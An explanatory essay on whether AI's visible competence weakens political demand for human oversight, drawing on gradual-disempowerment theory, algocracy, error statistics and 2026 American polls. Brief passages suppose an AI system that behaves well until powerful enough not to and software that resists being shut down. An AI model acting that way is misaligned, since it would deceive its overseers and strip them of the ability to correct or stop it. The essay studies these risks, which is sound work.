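# Can strong AI performance erode the political constituency for human oversight?

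## What human oversight is and who demands it

Human oversight of an automated system is any arrangement that lets people approve, watch, stop, review or overturn what the system does. Governments and companies rely on it as a safeguard where software helps decide welfare claims, read medical scans or steer cars. Oversight costs money and takes attention, so it tends to last only as long as people demand it. People who see a system get things right week after week may stop demanding oversight, even though the system still does harm that oversight could catch.

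In a hypothetical benefits office, software recommends decisions on 10,000 claims a month, and a caseworker must read each file before the decision goes out. The software is right 99.5 per cent of the time. At first the caseworkers read closely and find few errors. After some months they start to skim, and eventually they approve files without opening them. The manager notices that reading the files changes almost no decisions and moves the staff to the phone lines. Although 50 people a month still get the wrong decision, nobody complains, because claimants now get an answer in a day instead of three weeks and the union is busy with other disputes.

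### The forms oversight takes

Human oversight began as approval before an action, which engineers usually call a "human in the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the approver to a gate because the process can't produce a decision without that person's contribution. Approval is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it degrades into rubber-stamping when cases arrive too fast. The same work considers approving every action inherently impossible for AI agents, which plan and carry out long chains of actions.

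Monitoring with the power to stop (a "human on the loop") leaves the machine running unless someone steps in. Baum and Laux call this a switch. If the overseer is away, a system that allows thirty seconds for a veto goes ahead, whereas a gate would make it wait for a signature. The European Union's AI Act is built around monitoring and intervention. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers of a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. Some actions happen too quickly for a person to intervene. Nobody can veto a car's emergency braking as it happens, for example, but someone can set the brakes' sensitivity beforehand.

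People can also review a decision after it is made. A claimant can ask for a person to look at the case again, or an auditor can check a sample of last month's files. An appeal can correct one decision, though usually after the claimant has gone some weeks without the money. An audit mostly comes too late to help the people in the sample, but it can lead to changes in the software that affect later claimants.

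Oversight also includes regulation of the system as a whole, which determines whether the office may use the software at all, on what evidence and within what limits. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, wants far more emphasis on this level. Under his proposed "institutional oversight", an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing and win public approval before using it. On the largest scale, Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments will keep the ability to restrain the development of advanced AI.

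Several of these writers use "human oversight" more narrowly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. Baum and Laux don't count someone who merely clicks "approve" on every case, since a person can be a necessary step in a process without being prepared to correct it. Green uses the term only for human judgement at the moment of a particular decision. These definitions are reasonable for people who design or criticise safeguards, but a question about demand needs the wider sense. A voter angry about the benefits software might be satisfied by a caseworker, a tribunal or a ban, and someone who gives up on approvals and asks for audits instead still wants control.

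### Who asks for it, and what it costs them

The constituency for oversight consists of the people and institutions willing to use their votes, money, effort or authority to get or keep it. It does not yet include someone who tells a pollster that humans should stay in charge but does nothing more.

People who demand human oversight want different things from it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why policymakers might put a person into an automated decision. The person can correct mistakes, give reasons to those affected, protect their dignity, take responsibility, slow the process down, or keep a job. Several of these reasons have nothing to do with accuracy, so they may not weaken as the software improves.

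For the general public, oversight works something like insurance. The stake is widely shared but small for each person, since nobody knows in advance who will be among the fifty and most people never will be. People pay for oversight through taxes and higher prices, and they get slower service. Pressing for it politically also takes attention they could give to other issues.

The people a system judges have a much larger stake in oversight, but only for a short time. Human review gives a refused claimant a chance of correction and a reason for the refusal, which helps them decide whether to accept or fight it. Green points out that a right to human review requires individuals to request it after the decision has hurt them, and many lack the means or don't know the right exists. People whose claims succeed have little reason to think about review.

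Workers whose jobs include the human role are better organised. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Teamsters union was backing a Massachusetts bill to require a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles, which would effectively rule out driverless rides. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported that in June 2026 leaders of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, called on politicians to impose significant AI regulations. Unions gain jobs and bargaining power from such rules, but campaigning for them uses up staff time and political favours. The overseers themselves may take the blame when something goes wrong. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017 after its crew lost track of which station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide,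 while nobody responsible for developing or deploying the confusing navigation system faced any known consequences.

Oversight gives regulators information, authority, and a named person to question when something goes wrong. To carry it out, they need inspectors and technical expertise, and they face quarrels with industry and complaints about delay. Courts also benefit from having someone who can explain a decision and answer for it, but hearings take up their time, and they generally have to wait for somebody to bring a case.

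Firms and public agencies are the most ambivalent group. A human check can save them from an expensive error or a lawsuit, and the law may require one before they can operate. It also adds wages and slows work, and a rival without it can undercut them. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one practitioner discussing the energy industry wanted people in the loop at the start and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. Whether that is sensible depends on where the confidence comes from. Firms can also want a human for appearance's sake, without wanting real oversight. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Green argues that this gives institutions an incentive to add a token reviewer to escape the restriction.

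### Trust, support, law and practice

Four things are easy to confuse in this debate: trust in a system, stated support for overseeing it, the oversight the law requires, and the oversight people actually carry out. Any one of them can change without the others changing.

Someone claiming benefits may come to trust the software that assesses claims completely and still want a person to sign any refusal. Distrust of the software doesn't reliably produce support for human oversight either, since someone who distrusts it may distrust the caseworkers more. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, caution that what people think, how they feel and what they do are separate matters, so survey answers are a weak guide to how people will vote or whether they will complain.

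Strong, organised support for oversight can also fail to produce a law. California's labour federation fought for a bill to stop AI "robot-bosses" from firing workers without human oversight. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to the Maritime Trades Department's *Federation*. Even a law that passes may not bind anyone for years. An annotated online copy of *Article 14* of the AI Act gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for one class of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for another.

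Oversight in practice can be weaker or stronger than the law requires. The invented office could keep its rule that a caseworker reads every file long after the reading has stopped. Another office, with no such rule, might check carefully because its director once had to apologise to a family on camera. A signature on a form doesn't show that oversight is effective. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an effective overseer must be able to make a relevant change and must know enough about the risk to choose the right one.

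### Good on average, bad in rare cases

The office's figure of 99.5 per cent is an average, so it doesn't show which claimants the errors affect. Suppose that 120 of the 10,000 monthly claims come from seasonal workers, whose wages arrive in irregular lumps, and that the software gets 40 of those wrong, or one in three. The other 9,880 claims then contain only ten errors, or about one in a thousand.

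Few people in the building are in a position to see this. A caseworker who reads 200 randomly chosen files a month will find one error on average, and in more than a third of months will find none. A wrongful refusal can look the same on paper as a correct one, and a claimant who gives up may never complain. The staff and the minister see visible competence, meaning good performance that users and officials can observe, as distinct from reliability in rare or hidden cases. The two often go together, but good results on ordinary claims don't establish that a system handles rare or hidden cases well.

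### What would count as erosion

Erosion here means that AI's visible competence reduces demand for oversight while harms that oversight could prevent or correct continue. Any of these conditions may not hold, in which case there is no erosion.

The constituency for oversight erodes only if demand for oversight falls; rising trust or sloppier checks are not enough. The caseworkers who began to skim showed automation complacency, which means monitoring a machine less closely because it has worked well so far. The constituency was still intact, since the manager, the union or the claimants could have insisted on proper reading. It shrank when the manager cut the reading time and nobody with a vote, a budget or a lawyer objected. Switching from one form of oversight to another doesn't count as erosion by itself. If the union had traded file-reading for a well-funded audit team, demand would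 have taken a different form and might even have grown.

Visible competence must also be a cause of the fall. This is the hardest part to establish because other things can reduce oversight, such as budget cuts, industry lobbying, fear of falling behind a competitor, or a shift in public attention to other issues like housing prices. The most informative comparison is between similar places under similar pressure, where people can see the system performing well in one place but not in the other.

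Finally, preventable harm has to continue. If the software's remaining errors are trivial, or if no reviewer would have caught them, then people who stop paying for review are right that it isn't worth the money. Green contends that people mostly cannot do the oversight that the rules assign to them, so preventability has to be shown case by case. Whether harm is preventable also depends on the form of oversight. Reading random files would seldom reveal the pattern among seasonal workers, but an audit of irregular earners would probably find it in an afternoon.

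Three observations would count against erosion. The first is that demand for oversight holds steady or rises through years of visibly good performance. The second is that demand falls just as far where the system performs badly, or where nobody can see how it performs, which would suggest that money or politics caused the decline. The third is that demand falls where the system works well, but a thorough search of unusual cases finds little harm that any affordable form of oversight would have prevented.

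Barnett, writing about public support for restraining AI development, argues that dependence on AI and enjoyment of its benefits could make restraint unpopular, while job losses and misuse could have the opposite effect. One position is that good performance erodes political support for oversight and so contributes to gradual disempowerment, a hypothesized process in which people lose influence over institutions as machines replace them, without any sudden takeover. The opposing position is that growing capability makes people want more control, because a stronger system can do more damage and threatens more livelihoods. A third position is that oversight should shrink where machines do better than the people who check them, and that the public is right to stop asking for it in those cases.

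## The argument that good performance weakens the demand for oversight

The strongest version of the argument that good performance erodes support for oversight combines points from several writers. Machines that do good work cheaply replace people, and institutions that no longer depend on people have less reason to listen to them. People have the power to object at first, but they see little reason to, because the machines serve them well, the remaining errors harm other people, and no disaster changes their minds. By the time they want control back, they no longer have the power to take it.

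### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want. They attribute this partly to deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, but mostly to these systems' reliance on human work and judgement. For example, customers can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and they can pay for it because they work too. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this kind of influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

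The process begins when machines become competitive substitutes for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to harder ones. AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the harder tasks that displaced workers would turn to. A firm that insisted on strict human oversight would then lose business to a rival that let the machines decide. Firms and workers would also stop investing in skills they expected machines to take over, well before the machines were ready. That would directly weaken oversight, because someone who never learned to assess a benefits claim can't reliably judge when to overrule the software.

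Institutions need people less once machines do the work. Governments have always depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues credit that dependence with much of what citizens have won, including public schooling and wider political rights. They compare a government living on the profits of AI to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil money and so needs its citizens' cooperation less. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a government with automated forces would have less reason to worry about refusals.

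People then lose the means to correct institutions. Elections and oversight board meetings continue, but politicians turn to AI for advice on what laws to pass and how to write them. Decisions become too complex for a person to review, and any review may depend on more AI. In the milder version of this future, life could look good by the usual measures, with lower crime and better public services, while people have less say in it.

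Losses of human influence in one part of society also worsen losses elsewhere. Companies with growing profits can spend them on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and the resulting rules and attitudes bring in more profit. Attempts to fix one loss can also worsen another. If the state taxes AI companies and supports people who have lost their jobs, those people keep an income but now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that people would simply notice the trend and coordinate to stop it.

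Only parts of this argument rest on observation. The tobacco campaign happened, and political scientists have been writing about rentier states since the 1980s. But the paper's own economic figures show no replacement of human labour so far. The share of American GDP that goes to labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Replacement on the scale that Kulveit and colleagues describe is a forecast. The oil comparison also has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them.

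This argument also doesn't fully address demand, because Kulveit and colleagues mainly explain how people could lose the power to control institutions, whereas erosion means losing the wish to. They come closest to explaining a loss of that wish in a passage on incentives. They expect that as AI systems prove effective, companies will feel more pressure to adopt them, states will see a greater strategic need for them, and individuals will benefit more from embracing them. These incentives explain why people would want more AI, but not why they would want less supervision of it. People can want both AI and supervision, just as most airline passengers like flying and would still prefer to have a pilot on board.

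### Better results as the case against resisting

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and thereby limit how people can take part in them. Government decisions need to be legitimate because people must obey them. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends partly on good results and partly on whether the people affected can participate in the process and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms makes participation and understanding harder, so it threatens legitimacy even when the results are excellent.

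Danaher models this on an older worry about rule by experts, which the philosopher David Estlund called the threat of epistocracy. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people are better at reaching good outcomes, it seems to follow that those people should be in charge. Danaher replaces the experts with algorithms. This threat can "sneak up on us", because officials adopt each system for respectable reasons, such as speed and accuracy, and end up with an arrangement that nobody can understand.

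Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each incoming item to whatever shelf has room, so unrelated products sit side by side. The method wastes less and moves stock faster, but the workers can't find anything without the software's directions.

Danaher argues that blocking algorithmic systems would mean giving up their benefits, and that the loss would grow as the systems improve. This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants more oversight. Tax agencies are short of staff, and software can search financial records for signs of evasion without tiring. Algorithms already predict better than human experts in certain fields, and they might be fairer than officials if designers can keep out officials' unconscious biases. Danaher prefers to look for ways of keeping people involved, but doubts that human review, or any other single measure, would be enough.

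Supporters of oversight must then argue against benefits that everyone can see, in defence of something much harder to point to. That is a good reason to expect demand for oversight to fall, though Danaher gives no measurements of whether it does. The warehouse is weak evidence, since the workers follow the software because their employer installed it, whatever they think of the results. Greater accuracy also doesn't reduce the loss that worries Danaher, because someone who wants to understand the decisions that govern them has just as much reason for concern when the error rate drops from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

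### Fewer errors per person, more errors in total

Suppose an automated system makes 1 million decisions a year and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. Some years later it makes 50 million and gets 0.1 per cent wrong. This twentyfold drop in the error rate matters a great deal to people who care only about errors, but the number of wrong decisions has risen from 20,000 to 50,000 a year.

A typical user would be unlikely to guess this. If errors are independent and equally likely for everyone, someone who meets the system ten times a year at first has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one error in that year (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Later, the chance falls to about 1 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰).

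People also hear about fewer errors from others. Someone with fifty acquaintances who use the system as often would at first know roughly nine people who had suffered an error in the past year. Later, more likely than not, none of the fifty would have suffered one.

As the AI makes fewer errors, each one takes longer to find. At ten minutes a file, a reviewer reading random files needs about eight hours to find an error when one file in fifty contains one, and about four working weeks when one in a thousand does.

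So total harm has grown while each person's reason to worry about it has shrunk. But the number of people with a grievance has grown too. If each user encounters the system ten times a year, and the number of users has grown from 100,000 to 5 million, then the number who suffer at least one error in a year has risen from about 18,300 to about 49,800. Political pressure often depends more on absolute numbers than on shares. A campaign can start with a few dozen determined people, a law firm considering a group claim looks at how many clients it could sign up, and a newspaper may need only one good case. If one victim in a thousand becomes a campaigner, the number of campaigners rises from about 18 to about 50.

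Organised demand for oversight could therefore grow while ordinary users lose interest. Victims of errors would still struggle to win support, since they would be asking the 99 per cent of users who had no trouble to help pay for checks. Much depends on whether the victims can find each other, which is easier for people with something in common, such as the seasonal workers in the benefits office, than for people affected at random.

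The fall from 18 to 1 per cent in this example also depends on the extra decisions going to new users. If the original 100,000 people had instead each encountered the system 500 times a year, their chance of at least one error would have risen to about 39 per cent. At around 200 encounters a year, it would have stayed at 18 per cent. A tool that people use every working day could therefore become twenty times as accurate and still make errors affecting a larger share of its users each year than before. Public indifference is more likely with systems that many people encounter occasionally, such as those in a benefits office or a court, than with systems they use every day.

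### What a clean record proves

People also judge a system by its record, and a spotless record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* in every case, independently of what happened before. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, look for the value of *p* at which a run that clean would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

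(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* cases with no failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* (the "rule of three").

An official who checks 3,000 random decisions, more than most offices would, and finds no errors can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent. If a system makes 50 million decisions a year, an error rate of 0.1 per cent means 50,000 wrong ones. To be equally confident that there are no more than 50 a year, the official would need to check 3 million decisions and find no errors.

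An individual user has far less evidence. By the same standard, ten good decisions in a row rule out only failure rates above 26 per cent. (This is the exact bound, since the shortcut is too rough for so few cases.) Even when the system was getting 2 per cent of decisions wrong, 82 per cent of users would have had a year without errors. Personal experience would have reassured most of them long before the system improved.

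A clean record still has value, because the bound is the pessimistic end of the range and the true rate may be much lower. But the rule holds only if somebody would notice a failure and future cases resemble past ones. If the official's 3,000 files came from the benefits office, only about 36 would belong to seasonal workers. Even if all 36 were correct, the error rate for that group could be as high as 8 per cent. A software update weakens the record further, because the old cases tested a different version.

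Whether people read too much into a clean record is a question for psychology. Laboratory studies of complacency suggest that people who supervise reliable machines often become less vigilant.

### Accidents that never happen

Safety work helps prevent accidents that could build support for a ban on AI research. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity might survive extremely powerful AI. Scientific barriers could prevent anyone from building it, or humanity could ban the research. If it is built, the systems' goals might give them no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable any that do have such a reason. A ban is difficult because there is no consensus about the danger, AI is lucrative, and any country that stops can expect its rivals to continue. An accident could reduce some of these obstacles by convincing people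 that the danger is real and giving governments an occasion to act together.

On this view, preventing accidents can make people less likely to halt dangerous research. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a system built in 2030 could destroy a small city, but safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody halts the research. Ten years later, a more powerful system gets past the 2030 safeguards and destroys humanity. They conclude that people who take the prospect of a ban seriously should work on "accident leveraging", which means using any accident or near-accident that occurs to build support for a ban.

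Few accidents would serve the purpose, because a suitable one would have to be big enough to alarm people, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to blame on a defect that engineers could fix. Small accidents are likely but change little, and large ones may never happen. The historical record is mixed, as Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge. The Hindenburg disaster ended airship travel, and nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build. But air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet neither has been banned. Those deaths are spread over time and place, much like the 50,000 wrong decisions.

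Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, agree that people are likely to become complacent without significant accidents, but they reject the strategy. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never happen and may not be necessary. They also doubt that the strategy would work, because companies could describe a small accident as a technical glitch, and a near-extinction might come too late to be useful. Their biggest worry is that there may be no warning, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was powerful enough not to. The rule of three would then be useless, since past cases would provide no evidence about the one that mattered.

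Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on job losses to rouse the public. Mass unemployment is hard to dismiss as a glitch, it affects people who have never thought about AI safety, and unions already exist to organise them. But Sterri and Skjelbred think this works only if automation comes fast. When jobs disappear slowly, workers may blame themselves for failing to retrain, and governments can calm them with small concessions. If they are right, job losses may not lead workers to rise up against gradual disempowerment.

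In their published response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they never proposed causing accidents, only making use of those that happen. They don't know of good examples of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a field, though they mention that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law that grew out of worries about automation. They add that angry workers in the United States have little influence over Chinese policy. And fast automation might make a ban harder to achieve, because AI becomes harder to remove as an economy relies on it more.

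The dispute concerns a worldwide ban on AI research, which is a far bigger demand than an audit of benefits software. A local scandal might be enough to get the audit. But both sides assume that people seldom demand restraint until they have seen harm, and that assumption applies to the audit too. The disasters they cite make it plausible, but neither paper tests it. Cappelen and colleagues allow that a near-accident might be enough. In that case there would be no need for casualties, but the public would have to be told about it.

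### Why people might not object in time

Even when experts know about a harm, governments may not act on it. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) blames this on "policy myopia", the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow, structural risks. Sahoo imagines a future in which very advanced AI systems filter the news governments receive and help decide where money goes.

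Three things then go wrong. The systems amplify whatever is dramatic, so officials spend on emergencies and put off prevention. The analysts who could have spotted slow problems leave or are reassigned to the latest crisis, until the institution can no longer afford to rebuild the expertise it has lost. And the AI systems keep applying values that people wrote into them years earlier, with nobody left who can challenge them. Throughout, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so skipping it seems sensible each time.

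Sahoo supports this with a simulation in which human capacity decays past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Combining formal ways to contest decisions with rules that reserve attention for high-impact problems delays this to 25 to 35 years. The simulation shows what follows from a set of equations, so it is better evidence that the mechanism is coherent than that any real institution will decline at that speed.

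Myopia could also increase oversight, because officials who react to dramatic events would react to a dramatic AI failure. Policy myopia alone would therefore produce bursts of oversight after scandals, with neglect in between. The steady decline that Sahoo describes is more plausible for harms that never make the news.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) asks why people would put up with any of this. The paper criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which describes a "boiling frog" scenario in which lesser harms from AI accumulate until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. According to Jedlička, both accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and treat the public as onlookers. But people form opinions about what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke power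 looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and creative workers have more recently gone on strike for rules on AI. Some people resist simply because they feel that something is taking away their freedom. Resistance would also vary from place to place, since the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions.

This is a convincing objection to the idea of a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness, but a weaker objection to the idea of erosion. The machine-breakers were fighting for their livelihoods, so their example shows that people resist machines that hurt them, while erosion concerns the much larger group whom the machines serve well. Jedlička also notes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and expects AI to create a bloc of "AI-loyalists", workers and companies whose incomes depend on AI's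 continued expansion. This bloc would be a constituency against oversight. Jedlička concedes, too, that the slide could continue gradually for an extended period before unrest suddenly interrupted it. Much preventable harm could happen in that period.

Kulveit and colleagues' own answer is that governments with AI surveillance and policing could predict unrest and shut it down. But this applies only late in the process. In the early years people can still vote, sue and strike, so if they fail to protect their influence then, the reason has to be that they don't see the need, don't care enough or can't coordinate. AI's visible competence is one possible explanation for that failure.

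Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every step in a chain like this needs its own evidence. They point out that handing over decisions doesn't by itself disempower people, because they may still have the right to decide, alternatives to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

By that standard, the evidence is best for the early steps. Algorithms outperform experts at some tasks, and people check reliable machines less carefully. The history of oil states indirectly supports the step about what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens. But the idea that good service leads voters, unions or courts to stop asking for oversight is so far an inference from incentives, and testing it would require evidence about what those people want and do. The idea that they couldn't get oversight back later is even more speculative, because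 the manager who moved the caseworkers to the phone lines could move them back next year if some of them still remembered how to assess a claim.

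## The argument that growing capability strengthens the demand, and what polls show

The opposing argument also starts from the fact that AI keeps getting better. More capable AI can do more damage and take more jobs, and it may become harder to stop, so people who see it improve should want more control over it. American polls from 2026 fit this prediction fairly well. Large majorities want AI under human control, and support for regulation has grown over a year of rapid progress, though it is harder to show that the progress caused the support.

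### Why better AI might worry people more

One reason is that people give more capable systems more important work. The expected harm from a system is roughly its chance of failing multiplied by the harm a failure would do. If new software makes a twentieth as many mistakes as the old, but people trust it with decisions where a mistake does a hundred times as much harm, the expected harm goes up fivefold.

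Fear of losing jobs to AI doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. Such trucks would threaten his job more as they got better at driving.

Capability also makes loss of control easier to imagine. The worry that software will resist being shut down makes more sense for a system that can plan, write code and break into computers than for a spreadsheet.

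In the erosion argument, good performance is evidence that a system is reliable, while in this one it is evidence that the system is powerful. Which of these people notice may depend on the kind of system. Benefits software that gets better at assessing claims is still doing the same job, so its record is at least relevant. A general-purpose model may be able to do things this year that it couldn't do last year, and a good record on the old tasks offers little reassurance about the new ones. Demand for oversight could therefore fall for narrow systems, as opposition to robotaxis has, while it rises for AI in general. Most national polls ask about AI in general, so they could miss falling demand for oversight of narrow systems such as benefits software.

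### The public as a thermostat

Political scientists have a well-known model of how demand for a policy rises and falls. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops once the room is warm enough. People ask for more of a policy when the government provides less than they want, and they ask less as it provides more. If *P\** is the level of policy the public prefers and *P* is the actual level, then the public's demand for more, *R*, is the difference:

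*R* = *P\** − *P*

So demand can rise because people's preferences have changed or because policy has. A poll question about whether the government is doing "too little" measures *R*, not *P\**.

Wlezien tested the model on American federal spending in the 1970s and 1980s. Surveys had regularly asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defence and on various social programmes. Wlezien subtracted the "too much" share from the "too little" share and compared changes in the result with changes in the money Congress approved. When Congress approved more, public demand for a further increase fell. Preferences could also shift for reasons other than changes in spending. For defence, Wlezien expected people to prefer higher spending when the Soviet Union seemed more threatening, and used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a rough measure of the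 threat.

In this model, growing AI capability would correspond to the Soviet threat. It raises the level of control people prefer, and if the government does nothing, the gap between preferred and actual control widens. Congress had passed none of the major bills on advanced AI by early December 2026, so the model predicts strong demand for action. That matches the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, which reports that 65 per cent of those surveyed said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

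The model also predicts that demand will drop once rules pass, and this drop would be easy to mistake for erosion. On a scale of control from 0 to 100, for example, the public might prefer 60 while the law provides 20, a gap of 40. The gap would shrink to 20 if a new law raised the actual level to 40, but also if people became complacent and their preferred level fell to 40. The same poll question would show the same drop in both cases, so the drop alone couldn't show whether the public had received some of the control it wanted or had come to want less.

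A further difficulty is that people respond to the policy they hear about. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Stuart Soroka and Wlezien discuss their finding that news coverage gives the public a good signal of where national policy is heading. With spending, the headline figure is usually a fair guide to what the government has done. With AI, a president could sign a law requiring a human reviewer for every automated decision, and the coverage might satisfy people and reduce their demand for oversight even if the reviewers only click "approve" and add no protection.

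The thermostatic model may not apply to AI. Wlezien expected it to work where policy is clearly defined and salient (salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, whichever side they take), but AI regulation has no annual budget figure for the public to react to. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner also apply the model only to issues that divide the parties, and think other issues follow different patterns. So far, AI only partly divides the parties.

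### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. The survey ran on 24–28 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Democrats were more worried about the pace than Republicans (76 against 54 per cent), but the parties put similar weight on human control. According to Fortune, about eight in ten adults called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between innovation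 and control.

"Human control" is also a vague phrase. People could call it very important whether they were thinking of killer robots or a caseworker with a file. A Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, conducted on 22–28 June 2026, was more specific. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that people would generally accept AI for administrative and medical tasks but largely didn't want it working without human review. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with its use for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. People were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding insurance claims, which is similar to what the software in the benefits office does.

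Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in early October 2026, up six points from December 2025, while 12 per cent wanted less. Those who wanted more included 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans. Respondents were less clear about who should do the regulating. Asked to pick the three bodies they trusted most, 48 per cent included independent experts and 33 per cent a new federal agency, while 17 per cent trusted none of the options.

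Results like these depend on wording. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys of randomly recruited respondents. Many people chose a middle answer when pollsters offered one, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. People can also want control over AI without wanting to get rid of it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.

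### A jump in 2023, then a plateau

Polls from a single year can't show whether demand rises with capability. The longest yearly series comes from Pew, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives the results as percentages of American adults:

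| Year | More excited | Equally concerned and excited | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 45 | 37 |
| 2022 | 15 | 46 | 38 |
| 2023 | 10 | 36 | 52 |
| 2024 | 11 | 38 | 51 |
| 2025 | 10 | 38 | 50 |
| 2026 | 9 | 37 | 52 |

Pew's question wording has varied slightly. Roser notes that in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. Pew treats the answers as one trend, and the change in wording can hardly explain a jump that came two years later.

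Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. Concern then stayed within two points for three years, while the models improved greatly and more people used them. Dreksler and colleagues describe a steady increase in use, and Quinnipiac University's polling institute reported in the title of its March 2026 survey that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened.

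This plateau fits neither argument well. Concern should have fallen after 2023 if visible competence made people stop worrying, and kept rising if capability made them worry more. The two effects may have cancelled out, or the question may be too general to detect either, since it is about how people feel and doesn't mention oversight. None of these polls has tracked views on oversight itself for a comparable period.

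A second series, from Gallup and Bentley University, is more informative because it also covers how well people think AI performs. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. Over the same three years, people became less likely to say that AI does worse than humans at driving (down seven points), giving financial advice (down six) and giving medical advice (down five). The shift was mostly towards the view that AI does about as well as a person.

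The fall to 31 per cent is what we would expect if the erosion argument were right, but it didn't last. By 2026 people rated AI's abilities more highly than in 2023, and they were about as likely to think it harmful as they had been then. Fear for jobs probably contributed to the reversal, since the share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade rose from 73 to 79 per cent in a year.

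The change was sharpest among adults under 30. The share of them who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026. McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, likewise found young adults the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. Gallup cites other research in which Generation Z adults grew more negative while continuing to adopt the technology, so avoiding AI doesn't explain their views. Many young adults are also looking for a first job, and the share of under-30s expecting AI to cut jobs rose 13 points in a year.

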